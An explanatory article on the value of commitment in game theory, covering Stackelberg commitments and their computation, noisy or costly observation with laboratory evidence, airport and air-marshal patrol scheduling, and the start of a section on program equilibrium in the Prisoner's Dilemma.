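Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala's *Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To* shows the programs as regions on a map of the leader's strategies. In its example, each player has three actions, called X, Y and Z here, and the leader picks the row.

| | X | Y | Z |
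|---|---|---|---|
| **X** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Y** | 4, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Z** | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

The follower wants to match the leader's most likely action. The leader's mixed strategies form a triangle with a pure action at each corner, and the follower's replies divide it into three regions. Where the follower replies with X, the leader earns 4 times the probability of Y, but Y cannot be more likely than X. The leader therefore does best in that region by mixing X and Y evenly, which earns 2. It can earn at most 2/3 where the follower replies with Y and at most 1 where the follower replies with Z, so it commits to the even mixture of X and Y. In the simultaneous game, the leader's best equilibrium earns it 1.

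Solving these programs is much easier than finding an equilibrium. Conitzer notes that nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for finding even one Nash equilibrium of a general two-player game. Deciding whether a game has an equilibrium whose total payoff exceeds a given figure is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also give fast methods for many other problems for which none is known.

### When the leader does not know the follower's payoffs

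The programs require the leader to know what the follower wants. A leader that does not know can try different commitments and watch the replies. Letchford and colleagues propose an algorithm that first samples strategies at random until it has found a point in every sizeable region where the follower's reply is the same. It then searches between points with different replies, halving the distance each time, until it locates the boundaries. Conitzer's game has only one boundary, and ten halvings locate it to within a thousandth.

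The method assumes that the leader meets a new follower each round, or one that ignores the future. A follower that expects to play again might do better by giving false replies. In Conitzer's game, it could play L unless the leader committed to D with a probability of at least 0.9. The leader would then settle on 0.9 and earn 2.1, while the follower would get 0.9 instead of 0.5.

The leader may also know which types of follower exist and how common each is, but not which one it faces. Suppose some followers in Conitzer's game get 4 instead of 1 when U meets L. These followers reply with R only if the probability of U is at most 0.2. A leader that commits to playing U with probability 0.2 gets R from both types and earns 2.2. If it commits to even odds, it earns 2.5 from the ordinary type and 0.5 from the second type. Even odds are better if fewer than 15% of followers are of the second type.

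With many types, the leader has to consider which combination of replies to aim for. Ten types with three actions each give 59,049 possible combinations. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that finding the best commitment in such games is NP-hard. Letchford (2013) adds in *Computational Aspects of Stackelberg Games* that in many cases fast algorithms can't find even a good approximation.

### Commitments that come with a recommendation

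Conitzer and Korzhyk (2011), in *Commitment to Correlated Strategies*, merged the separate programs for a two-player game into one. Its variables are the probabilities of each pair of leader and follower actions. The leader commits to draw a pair from this distribution, recommend the follower's action to the follower, and play its own. The constraints ensure that the follower can't expect to do better by taking a different action, given what the recommendation reveals about the leader's action.

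In Conitzer's game, the follower obeys a recommendation to play L if the pair (U, L) is at least as likely as (D, L), and obeys a recommendation to play R if (D, R) is at least as likely as (U, R). The leader's best distribution puts half the probability on (U, R) and half on (D, R), so the recommendation is always R and the leader earns 2.5.

A constant recommendation is enough in every two-player game. If an optimal plan sometimes recommended L and sometimes R, the leader's average payoff would be at least as high after one recommendation as after the other. The leader could give that recommendation every time and choose its own action with the same odds it already used when giving it. The follower would face the same odds as before, so it would still obey. The recommendation would then carry no information, so the leader would be committing to a mixed strategy.

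Conitzer and Korzhyk compared the two methods on games with 50 actions per player, generating 50 games for each of many payoff patterns. The single program was usually much faster, except on random zero-sum games. Preliminary tests suggested that it scales less well to larger games, perhaps because it needs more memory.

### Why the leader does at least as well as in equilibrium

Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir proved in 2010 that in a two-player game, the best mixed commitment earns the leader at least as much as any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. This is because the leader can always commit to its strategy from that equilibrium, and every action the follower uses in the equilibrium is a best response to it. If the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor, the leader gets at least its equilibrium payoff, and a different commitment may earn more.

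Their theorem also covers correlated equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a pair of actions and tells each player only their own, and each player is willing to obey if the other does. Nash equilibria are the special case in which the two actions are drawn independently. Conitzer and Korzhyk's single program gives a short proof. It includes the follower's constraints for a correlated equilibrium but not the leader's, because a committed leader has no choice left to make, and removing constraints cannot lower the leader's maximum payoff.

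In Conitzer's game, those constraints reduce the leader's payoff from 2.5 to 1. A mediator could never get the leader to play D, because switching to U always gains the leader 1. If the leader never plays D, the follower has no reason to play R, so only (U, L) remains.

In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the best mixed commitment earns exactly the equilibrium payoff. In the penny-matching game, a child who commits to tossing the coin, which is the equilibrium strategy, wins half the time. A child who has to reveal the coin always loses, so a leader limited to pure commitments can do worse than in the simultaneous game.

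### When following pays better than leading

The theorem compares the leader's payoff with what the same player would get without commitment. The follower may still get more than the leader. Suppose two firms have no costs, and each firm's sales equal 4 minus its own price plus its rival's price. If they set prices at the same time, both charge 4, sell 4 units and earn 16.

If one firm commits to a price *p* first, the rival's best response is (4 + *p*)/2. The leader's profit is then *p*(6 − *p*/2), which is highest when *p* is 6. The rival then charges 5.

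| | Leader's price | Follower's price | Leader's profit | Follower's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Simultaneous choice** | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| **Commitment by one firm** | 6 | 5 | 18 | 25 |

The leader gains 2 because its high price encourages the rival to raise its own. The rival gains more, 9, because it undercuts the leader. Both firms prefer this outcome to simultaneous choice, but each would rather go second. In the earlier example, where firms committed to quantities, the leader also earned 18, but the follower's profit fell to 9.

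### Two or more followers

If there are several followers, they play a game among themselves after the leader commits. The leader's payoff may then depend on which equilibrium they reach. Even if they always reach the one that is best for the leader, finding it is NP-hard.

The guarantee that commitment does at least as well as any correlated equilibrium also fails with two followers. Suppose the leader has only one action, and each follower chooses whether to yield or push. Both followers get 6 if both yield and 0 if both push. If only one yields, it gets 2 and the other gets 7. The leader gets 1 if both yield and 0 otherwise. In the followers' Nash equilibria, the probability that both yield is at most 4/9. A mediator can raise it to 1/2 by recommending "both yield" half the time and each of the two one-sided outcomes a quarter of the time. The leader has only one action to commit to, so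 it can't match that result unless it sends recommendations of its own.

Conitzer and Korzhyk give an example in which recommendations make a commitment more valuable. The manager of a wildlife refuge goes to one of two open places, A or B, and wants a lion to come out into the open. The lion can go to A or B or hide, and wants only to avoid people. A photographer can go to A or B or stay home, and will go out only if the chance of finding the lion is at least one half.

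The manager's best plan is to toss a coin between A and B, tell the lion to go to the other place, and tell the photographer to stay at home. The lion then meets nobody, the photographer has only a 50% chance of guessing where it is, and the manager earns 1. Without recommendations, randomizing between A and B would keep the lion in hiding. If the manager instead commits to A, the lion can safely visit B only half the time, because going more often would attract the photographer. The manager then earns at most 0.5.

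The single program extends to any number of followers and can still be solved in polynomial time. When a leader has several followers, the best plan with private recommendations may therefore be easier to compute than the best plan without them.

### The size of the gain

*On the value of commitment* (Letchford, Korzhyk and Conitzer, 2014) distinguishes the benefit of committing to a pure strategy, the benefit of committing to a mixed one, and the ratio between the two payoffs. In Conitzer's game, a pure commitment doubles the equilibrium payoff and a mixed one multiplies it by 2.5, so the mixed commitment earns 1.25 times as much as the pure one.

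These ratios have no upper limit across games in general. If the leader's payoffs in column R were 101 and 100 instead of 3 and 2, U would still dominate D and the equilibrium would still give the leader 1, while committing to D would give it 100. In the penny game, if a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, the best pure commitment gives the leader 0 and the best mixed one gives it 0.5.

### The optimum sits on a knife edge

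If the leader commits to exactly even odds in Conitzer's game, the follower gets 0.5 from either reply. If the follower then chooses L, the leader gets 0.5 instead of 2.5. That is worse for the leader than not committing, which would give it 1.

Game theorists call the solution a strong Stackelberg equilibrium if the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor, and a weak one if the follower breaks them against the leader. The usual defense of the favorable assumption is that the leader can shift its probabilities slightly to make its preferred reply strictly better for the follower, as it does by playing U with probability 0.49. Von Stengel and Zamir showed that this works for almost all payoff tables, so the leader can get as close as it likes to the favorable result even if every tie goes against it.

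Adjusting the odds to break a tie does not work in every game. Suppose the follower in Conitzer's game gets 1 instead of 0 when the leader plays D and the follower plays L. R is then never better for the follower than L, and is equally good only if the leader is certain to play D. If the follower breaks that tie in the leader's favor, the leader gets 2. Otherwise the leader can get at most 1, however it adjusts the odds.

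Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, call an optimal commitment unstable if the follower has another best response to it that leaves the leader worse off. They prove that if the leader's payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability 1 the optimal commitment is unique and is either pure, or mixed and unstable. If the follower's payoffs are random too, a pure optimal commitment is stable.

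The map of the leader's strategies shows why. Within each region, the leader's payoff changes at a constant rate in any given direction, so the best point is a corner of the region. A corner that is not a pure strategy lies on a boundary where the follower is indifferent between two replies. The tie is harmless only if the leader is also indifferent between those two replies, which almost never happens with random payoffs. In the three-by-three game above, the best mixture of X and Y earns the leader 2 if the follower picks X and 0.5 if it picks Y. Zero-sum games are an exception, because the leader is indifferent whenever the follower is.

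The leader's loss when the follower breaks a tie against it is seldom tiny. If the leader's payoffs are uniformly distributed between −*W* and *W*, then for large *W*, the probability that the optimal commitment is mixed and such a tie would lower the leader's payoff by at most Δ is no more than a constant times Δ/*W*.

Bulinski and colleagues advise leaders to choose a commitment that still works well if the follower makes small mistakes. In Conitzer's game, reducing the probability of U from 0.5 to 0.45 lowers the leader's payoff by 0.05, and the follower would then lose 0.1 by choosing L. A leader that expects the follower to overlook only differences smaller than 0.1 can count on 2.45. Reducing the probability more than necessary lowers the leader's payoff much less than reducing it too little, which can lose the leader about 2 if the follower chooses L. Committing to D outright gives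 the leader only 2, but the follower then loses 1 by choosing L.

A follower may also want only a good enough result and be indifferent to anything better. Bulinski and colleagues show that such a follower can sometimes reduce the leader's best payoff, which refutes a conjecture that this never happens. The numbers below describe one game of the kind they use.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 0, 1 | 4, 0 |
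| **D** | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

An ordinary follower chooses R if the leader plays U no more than half the time, so the leader can earn 3 on average by playing U and D with equal probability. A follower that only wants to guarantee itself at least 1 can always do so by choosing L. It will consider R only if the leader is certain to play D, which earns the leader at most 2. The conjecture does hold when the leader's optimal commitment in the original game is a pure strategy.

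### Games with several moves

In a game with several moves, the leader also commits to what it would do at points that play never reaches. Subgame perfection does not restrict a committed leader at those points, so the leader can plan a reaction that would hurt itself if it had to carry it out.

In Schelling's example of a threat combined with a promise, Column moves first and Row answers. Row's payoff comes first.

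| | I | II |
|---|---|---|
| **i** | 2, 5 | 4, 4 |
| **ii** | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |

Row earns 4 by committing to answer I with ii and II with i, but it can earn more with a mixed commitment. Row's threat to answer I with ii leaves Column with 1 if it chooses I, so Row doesn't have to offer Column 4 to make II attractive. Suppose Row keeps this threat but answers II with ii three-quarters of the time. Column then gets an average of 1 from II, the same as from I, and Row earns 4.75 if Column chooses II. Row never has to carry out the threat in that case, but without it Column would choose I and get 5.

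This reasoning extends to larger trees. Starting from the last moves, the leader works out the lowest payoff it could hold the follower to after each option. It can get the follower to take any path that pays the follower at least as much as the highest of these minimums on the other paths. The leader then picks the path and the odds that give it the highest payoff.

A mixed threat can also reduce the incumbent's loss when an entrant comes in by mistake. In the entry game, an even chance of a fight is enough to remove any expected gain from entering. If an entrant comes in by mistake, an incumbent committed to those odds gets 0.5 on average, compared with 0 if it had committed to certain fighting. When mistakes have probability *e*, the mixed commitment gives the incumbent an average payoff of 2 − 1.5*e*. This beats having no commitment as long as *e* is below two-thirds, while a commitment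 to certain fighting does so only if *e* is below one half. At exactly even odds the entrant is indifferent and might choose to enter, so the incumbent would set the probability of a fight slightly above one half.

A large game tree is still hard to solve when written as a table, because the table method needs a linear program for each of the follower's complete plans. A follower with 30 decision points and two options at each has more than a billion plans. Letchford looked for faster methods that work directly on the tree, but found them for only a few kinds of game. Unless otherwise noted, the table below assumes that players see all earlier moves and that nothing depends on chance. It also leaves out extra costs and restrictions.

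| Game | Commitment | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | Pure | Polynomial time |
| Tree with two players | Mixed | Polynomial time |
| Tree with three players | Mixed | NP-hard |
| Two players, with several routes to the same position | Pure | Polynomial time |
| Two players, with several routes to the same position | Mixed | NP-hard |
| Two players, with chance moves | Pure or mixed | NP-hard |
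| Two players, with hidden moves | Pure or mixed | NP-hard |

Chance moves make the best commitment harder to find because the follower cares about its average result across the branches. The leader can be harsh in one branch if it is generous enough in another, so it can no longer solve each branch separately.

The best commitment is even harder to compute in stochastic games, where players move among a set of situations and their actions affect both their current payoffs and the odds of which situation comes next. Letchford found that the problem is NP-hard in most reasonable versions, but gave an approximation algorithm for a setting that allows correlated strategies.

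The von Stengel–Zamir guarantee also fails here. Letchford describes one stochastic game in which commitment has an unlimited advantage over correlation, and another in which the reverse is true. The timing of signals also matters. In one of his examples, a signal has to come early but not too early.

### Paying the follower to cooperate

A leader can also commit to pay the follower if a particular outcome occurs. For any mixed strategy the leader chooses, the least it must pay on average to get a given reply is the follower's best payoff without payments minus the follower's payoff from that reply. The leader is left with the players' combined payoff from that reply minus the follower's best payoff without payments. In a two-player game, each linear program needs only one more variable, the average payment for the desired reply. The program subtracts this payment from the leader's payoff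 and adds it to the follower's payoff from the desired reply in each constraint that compares that reply with another.

Paying the follower to play R does not raise the leader's maximum payoff in Conitzer's game. Once the probability of U exceeds one half, each extra 0.01 of probability on U earns the leader 0.01 more but requires 0.02 more in payment. Payments do help in the altered version, where the follower gets 1 when D meets L. There, the follower is indifferent between L and R if the leader commits to D, and changing the odds cannot make the follower prefer R. If the leader commits to D and promises 0.01 for R, the follower strictly prefers R and the leader earns 1.99.

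The effect is much larger in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Committing to a fixed action doesn't help player 1 there, because player 2 defects either way. Suppose the payoffs are in money and player 1 can promise to pay player 2 for cooperating.

| Player 1 commits to | Player 2's payoff from defecting | Player 2's payoff from cooperating, before payment | Payment needed | Player 1's payoff after payment |
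|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **Defect** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

Player 1 does best by committing to defect and paying player 2 just over 1 to cooperate. Committing to defect lowers what player 2 can get by refusing, so a smaller payment is enough to make it cooperate. Player 1 earns almost 4, compared with 1 in equilibrium and 3 if both cooperated. Player 2 ends up barely better off than in equilibrium, and the players' combined payoff is 5 instead of the 6 they would get from mutual cooperation. Like the seller's promise to deliver, the promise to pay needs backing, such as a deposit with a third party that pays out automatically.

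## What if the other player cannot see the commitment clearly?

In every game so far, the follower has seen the leader's commitment perfectly. Real observers can misread what they see, receive false reports or not look at all. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, concluded that "even a slight amount of noise" eliminates the first mover's advantage.

### Why a follower would ignore a nearly perfect report

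In *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, Huck and Müller (1998) tested this claim in a laboratory with a game much like Bagwell's example. The payoffs are in German marks, and the leader picks the row.

| | S | C |
|---|---|---|
| **S** | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| **C** | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

S and C stand for the Stackelberg and Cournot outputs of two competing firms. C strictly dominates S for the leader, and the follower does best by matching the leader's choice. If they move simultaneously, then, both play C and the leader gets 3.20. If the leader moves first and the follower sees the move, the leader plays S, the follower matches it, and the leader gets 4.80.

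Now suppose the follower sees only a report of the leader's move, and the report is right 99% of the time. Then there is no equilibrium in which the leader is certain to play S. In equilibrium, the follower correctly anticipates the leader's strategy, so it would treat a report of C as an error and play S anyway. But if the follower plays S regardless of the report, the leader can switch to C and get 6.40 instead of 4.80.

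If the leader is certain to play C, the follower again ignores the report and always plays C. The leader then has no reason to change, because S would give it 1.60 instead of 3.20. This is the only equilibrium in pure strategies, and it has the same outcome as the simultaneous game.

Making the report more accurate does not help as long as errors remain possible. A perfect report shows C only if the leader played C, but with an error rate of even one in a million, a follower that is certain the leader played S can attribute a report of C to error. Bagwell showed that in any game of this kind, the pure-strategy equilibrium outcomes are exactly those of the simultaneous game if every report can follow every action and the follower has a single best reply to each action.

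### An equilibrium with a little doubt

van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this conclusion depends on considering only pure strategies. They showed that Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the Stackelberg outcome when the noise is small.

Let ε be the probability that the report is wrong. In this equilibrium of Huck and Müller's game, the leader plays S with probability 1 − ε. The follower always plays S after a report of S, and plays S with probability (1 − 4ε)/(2 − 4ε) after a report of C. If ε is 1%, the leader plays S 99% of the time, and the follower plays S about 49% of the time after a report of C.

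A report of C can now arise in two ways. Either the leader played S and the report is wrong, with probability 0.99 × 0.01, or the leader played C and the report is right, with probability 0.01 × 0.99. These are equally likely, so the follower expects 2.80 from either reply and is willing to mix.

The follower's 49% keeps the leader willing to mix. The follower plays S about 99.5% of the time if the leader plays S, but only about 49.5% of the time if the leader plays C. The leader earns an average of 4.78 in both cases, almost as much as it would earn with perfect observation.

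| Chance of a wrong report | Leader plays S | Follower plays S after a report of C | Leader's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 49% | 4.78 |
| 10% | 90% | 37.5% | 4.60 |
| 25% | 75% | 0% | 4.00 |

When more than a quarter of reports are wrong, this equilibrium disappears. For any given reply, the leader gains 1.60 by playing C instead of S, but it loses 3.20 if the follower changes its reply from S to C. The leader therefore sticks to S only if switching would change the follower's reply at least half the time. Above the 25% error rate, switching changes the reply less than half the time, even if the follower believes every report. *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game* (Turocy, 2016) computes the equilibria for Bagwell's own payoffs and finds the same limit. Turocy also notes that Bagwell had already pointed out the mixed equilibrium.

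With less noise than that, the game has a third equilibrium, in which the leader plays S with probability ε and earns little more than 3.20. Van Damme and Hurkens therefore needed a reason to expect the more favorable mixed equilibrium. They combined two existing theories of how rational players choose among equilibria, and the combined theory selects the more favorable one.

Their reply extends to many games with more players. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, found that for almost all payoffs, when the noise is small, the noisy game has an equilibrium outcome close to at least one subgame-perfect outcome of the game without noise. But Bhaskar (2009), in *Commitment and observability in a contracting environment*, found that if the leader must buy an essential input from a supplier that sets its own price, no mixed equilibrium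 of the noisy game comes close to the outcome with perfect observation.

The follower also has little reason to stick to its strategy in the mixed equilibrium. At 1% noise, it earns about 2.41 on average, and it would earn the same by ignoring the report and always playing S. If followers gradually began to ignore reports, leaders would do better by playing C, and followers would then learn to play C too.

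In *Does Noise Undermine the First-Mover Advantage?*, Schlag and Oechssler (2000) studied the game under many rules for how players learn or how successful strategies spread through a population. Under almost all of these rules, play could end up at the equilibrium in which the leader has no advantage, and often this was the only possible outcome.

### What people do with an unreliable report

Huck and Müller's experiment had three groups of 40 economics students, each with 20 leaders and 20 followers. The students played five rounds and never met the same opponent twice. Followers in one group saw the leader's move, while those in the other two received reports of it that were wrong 1% and 10% of the time, respectively.

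In the groups with noise, each leader wrote a choice on a sticker, stuck it inside an envelope and drew one of 100 numbered chips. The number determined whether the experimenters wrote a true or a false report of the choice on the outside. The follower had to choose a reply before opening the envelope. The table shows how many of the 20 leaders chose S in each round.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
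|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No noise** | 15 | 17 | 17 | 14 | 14 |
| **1% noise** | 13 | 16 | 18 | 17 | 19 |
| **10% noise** | 7 | 10 | 9 | 11 | 14 |

The numbers in the bottom two rows rose, whereas they would have fallen toward zero if play had moved toward Bagwell's pure equilibrium. In an extra ten-round session with 11 leaders and 10% noise, three leaders chose S in the first round and nine chose it in each of the last three rounds. The other two were the same people each time, and they said they found C less risky.

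The first round at 10% noise does fit Bagwell's prediction fairly well, so noise may matter more to inexperienced players. Oddly, S became less common in the later rounds without noise. Huck and Müller, who watched the sessions, suspected the students in that group were bored and switched for variety.

The followers seem to have taken reports at face value rather than randomizing as the mixed equilibrium requires. Across the noisy sessions, they answered a report of S with C only about 8% of the time. Huck and Müller's round-by-round tables also show that followers answered a report of C with S in 14 of 102 cases, or about 14%. The mixed equilibrium calls for that response 49% of the time at 1% noise and 37.5% at 10% noise. Against a follower that always believes the report, a leader facing 10% noise earns 4.48 on average from S and 3.52 from C.

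Believing every report is also a mistake that loses the follower little. If the leader always plays S, a trusting follower loses 1.60 marks whenever the report is wrong, which averages 0.016 marks per round at 1% noise and 0.16 at 10%. People have little chance to notice such a loss in five or ten rounds. This may be why the experiment and the work on learning suggest different conclusions, since a long enough learning process can respond to very small differences in payoff.

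The samples were small, and the increase over the five rounds was statistically clearer at 10% noise (*p* = 0.04) than at 1% (*p* = 0.07). Followers in every group saw a report, so the experiment cannot show how many leaders would have chosen S without one.

Huck and Müller took the last rounds as tentative support for van Damme and Hurkens's mixed equilibrium, although they had too few reports of C to properly test what it predicts for followers. The journal version, *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (2000), has four noise conditions instead of three. In its abstract, Huck and Müller again reject Bagwell's prediction for experienced players but no longer mention support for the mixed equilibrium.

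### When a report tells the follower something new

Bagwell's argument holds only if the follower is completely certain of what the leader will do. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, argue that such certainty is rare, because people usually have some doubt about another player's rationality, preferences or beliefs. A follower with such doubts can learn from a report, so the leader again has a reason to influence the report.

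Suppose the follower thinks that 2% of leaders are confused and play C regardless, and that reports are wrong 1% of the time. If the other, ordinary leaders all play S, a false report of C has probability 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0098, and a true one has probability 0.02 × 0.99 = 0.0198. A report of C is therefore about twice as likely to be true as false, and the follower answers it with C. An ordinary leader then earns 4.77 by playing S and 3.23 by playing C, so it plays S for certain.

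In this game, doubt has that effect only if it is greater than the noise. If reports were wrong 10% of the time, a 2% chance of a confused leader would not make the follower believe a report of C. The leader in van Damme and Hurkens's equilibrium creates the necessary doubt itself by playing C exactly as often as reports are wrong.

Private information can have a similar effect. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer describe a 1999 result by Giovanni Maggi for games in which the leader knows something the follower doesn't, such as the leader's production costs. A firm with low costs might produce more than one with high costs, so the follower cannot work out the leader's output in advance, even if it knows what each type of firm would do. Maggi found that when there is little noise, every equilibrium is close to the Stackelberg outcome, except possibly over a range in which different types of leader act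 alike.

### Missing reports do less damage than false ones

A follower may also see the leader's move perfectly on some occasions and not at all on others. If it knows when it has seen nothing, it can trust any move it does see.

In Huck and Müller's game, if the follower sees the leader's move, the leader gets 4.80 by playing S and 3.20 by playing C, so S is better by 1.60. If the follower sees nothing, its reply cannot depend on the move, and the leader gets 1.60 less from S than from C. The leader therefore prefers S whenever the chance of being seen is more than one half. In that case, a follower that sees nothing can work out that the leader will play S and plays S too, so the leader still gets 4.80.

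A leader thus gets the full benefit of commitment if the follower sees its move 51% of the time, but gets none in equilibrium if the follower instead receives a report of the move that is 74% accurate. The threshold depends on the payoffs. In a similar game that Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer analyse, the leader gains nothing if the follower's chance of seeing its move is below two-thirds and gets the full benefit if that chance is above three-quarters. They also cite experiments in which leaders did no worse when followers were more likely to see their moves, roughly as theory predicts.

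### When looking costs something

Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer describe a 2004 paper by the economist Felix Várdy in which the follower can see the leader's move perfectly but has to pay to do so. In a pure-strategy equilibrium, the follower already knows what the leader will do and has no reason to pay even a tiny amount to check. The leader knows that the follower won't look, so it plays as it would if both players moved at the same time.

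Várdy also found a mixed equilibrium that preserves the full value of commitment if looking is cheap enough. Suppose looking costs the follower 0.08 marks in Huck and Müller's game. The leader plays S 95% of the time, and the follower looks half the time and plays S whenever it hasn't looked. Looking gains the follower 1.60 marks if the leader has played C, which happens 5% of the time, so the average gain is 0.08, equal to the cost. The leader gets 4.80 from S. From C it gets 3.20 if the follower looks and 6.40 if it doesn't, which also averages 4.80.

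This equilibrium does not exist in many standard economic models. Morgan and Vardy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, show that in several models of quantity or price competition, a small cost of observing the leader's choice leads to the same equilibrium payoffs as if the follower could not observe it at all. Firms in these models choose from a continuous range of quantities or prices, and Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer explain that such games have no mixed equilibria under certain conditions. In the example of the two firms choosing how much to produce, the leader's profit would fall from 18 to 16. A leader that wants rivals to respond to its commitment therefore has good reason to let them observe it for free.

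The effect of an observation cost also depends on the type of competition. *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly* (Morgan and Várdy, 2005) compares two kinds of model in which rivals compete for a prize. Costly observation eliminates the value of commitment in contests, but commitment keeps its value in tournaments if the cost is small.

Imperfect rationality, like noise, can help the leader. Morgan and Vardy found that commitment regains its value under quantal-response equilibrium, in which players sometimes make mistakes but are less likely to make those that would reduce their payoff more. Because the leader might make a mistake, the follower has some reason to check what the leader did. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer report that in an earlier experiment by Morgan and Vardy, leaders kept their advantage when the cost of looking was low but lost it when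 the cost was high.

### Patrols that an attacker may or may not have watched

Security forces often have to plan without knowing how much an attacker has seen. Police at Los Angeles International Airport have used the ARMOR program to randomize both checkpoints on the roads to the terminals and patrols by bomb-sniffing dogs. A related program, IRIS, assigns armed air marshals to flights for the US Federal Air Marshal Service. Both programs treat the defender as a Stackelberg leader that commits to a mixed strategy. An attacker who watches for long enough can learn how often the police guard each terminal, but not where they will be on a given day.

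An attacker might also strike without watching first, especially if undercover officers make the patrols hard to observe. In *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014) asked whether a schedule designed for an attacker who watches still works well against one who doesn't. In games generally, it may not. In Conitzer's two-by-two game, for example, a follower that cannot see the leader's commitment to even odds and expects the ordinary equilibrium would play L, leaving the leader worse off than if it had not committed.

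Security games have more structure because the attacker chooses one target, and guarding that target always makes the attack worse for the attacker and better for the defender. Suppose one guard can protect either of two terminals, and both sides get 0 if the attacker attacks the guarded one.

| Terminal | Attacker's gain if unguarded | Defender's loss if unguarded |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2 | 3 |
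| **B** | 1 | 5 |

If the guard is at A two-thirds of the time, the attacker expects to gain 2/3 at either terminal. Guarding B more often would attract the attacker to A and increase the defender's loss there, while guarding A more often would attract the attacker to B, where the defender loses much more. Two-thirds is therefore the best commitment, provided the attacker breaks the tie in the defender's favor by choosing A.

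The defender also guards A two-thirds of the time in the Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. In that equilibrium, the attacker chooses A five-eighths of the time, which leaves the defender indifferent about where to put the guard. With the same schedule, the defender loses an average of 1 if the attacker watches and 1.875 if the attacker doesn't.

Korzhyk and colleagues proved that the best schedule to commit to is always a Nash equilibrium strategy if a guard or patrol that can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of that group. A schedule cannot be the best commitment if it leaves the attacker with a higher expected gain than the minimum the defender could hold it to. The defender could improve on it by increasing protection at all of the attacker's favorite targets together, which would keep them equally attractive but make an attack on any of them less harmful. The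 best schedule therefore holds the attacker's highest expected gain to that minimum, and in these games every schedule that does so is a Nash equilibrium strategy.

The defender also doesn't have to guess which equilibrium an unobservant attacker has in mind, because any of the defender's equilibrium strategies is a best response to any of the attacker's. This is true only if the attacker plays an equilibrium strategy. If the attacker chooses a target on some other basis, the defender might have a better alternative.

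The airport meets the condition because each police unit covers one place at a time, but the air marshals' schedules do not, because a marshal who flies out also has to fly back. Korzhyk and colleagues give an example with four targets in two fixed pairs and one guard.

| Target | Pair | Attacker's payoff: guarded / unguarded | Defender's payoff: guarded / unguarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | First | 2 / 5 | 10 / 9 |
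| **2** | First | 3 / 4 | −2 / −3 |
| **3** | Second | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| **4** | Second | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 |

The attacker never wants targets 3 or 4, so in the simultaneous game the defender always guards the first pair. The attacker then chooses target 2, and the defender gets −2. A defender that can commit does much better by guarding the first pair only half the time. This makes target 1 as attractive as target 2, and if the attacker chooses target 1, the defender gets 9.5. But an attacker who has not observed the commitment and expects the equilibrium of the simultaneous game would still choose target 2, and the defender would get −2.5.

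In principle, a marshal who takes two flights could cover only one and travel as an ordinary passenger on the other. The marshal would then have to be committed to doing nothing if that other flight were hijacked, and attackers would have to believe it.

Korzhyk and colleagues also tested computer-generated games that do not meet their condition. The best commitment was still a Nash equilibrium strategy in nearly all of them, but often not when the attacker could hit several targets at once.

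The use of ARMOR and IRIS shows that security agencies can fit randomized schedules to real staff and working rules, but it is weak evidence that the schedules deter attackers. Attacks on airports are so rare that several years without one would be likely under almost any patrol, and nobody can count the people who watched the patrols and gave up. The case for using a Stackelberg schedule when the attacker may not have watched rests on proofs and computer-generated games, both of which treat the attacker's payoffs as known, but a real defender has to estimate them.

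## What changes when programs can read each other's code?

A follower who watches patrols or receives reports has to infer what the leader has committed to. If a player delegates its choice to a computer program, the other player may be able to read the commitment directly, because the program's code determines what it will do, including how it will respond to the other player's program. Two players can therefore make their actions depend on each other's before either acts, which is what cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma requires when both choose at the same time.

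### Submitting a program instead of an action

In a program game, each player submits a program that takes the text of the other player's program as input and outputs an action. The players then get the payoffs that the original game assigns to those actions. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" for a Nash equilibrium of the program game. Some programs never finish running, so researchers either exclude them or give them a default action, such as defecting.

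In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the best response to an unconditional commitment to cooperate is to defect. Suppose player 1 instead submits a program that cooperates only if player 2's program does. Player 2 then gets 3 by submitting a program that cooperates and at most 1 by submitting one that defects.

The hard part is writing the condition. If each program's action depends on the other's action, neither program has anything to start from.

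### Programs that cooperate only with exact copies

The simplest solution is to make the action depend on the other program's text, which exists before either program runs. A program can compare the other program's text with its own, cooperate if they are identical, and defect otherwise. If both players submit this program, each gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the other player's program defects, and the player who deviated gets at most 1.

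The program needs access to its own text to make the comparison. The rules of the game can supply that text, or the programmer can use a well-known trick for writing programs that reproduce their own code. According to *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), this program was the earliest found to sustain cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and it appears in work by four researchers between 1984 and 2004.

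*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses the name CliqueBot for a program that cooperates only with programs identical to itself. If two programmers both submit CliqueBot but one adds a comment or renames a variable, the programs no longer match and both defect, even though they follow the same rule. A programmer could add a list of other acceptable texts, but would have to work out in advance which programs to include.

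### Which payoffs can a program equilibrium support?

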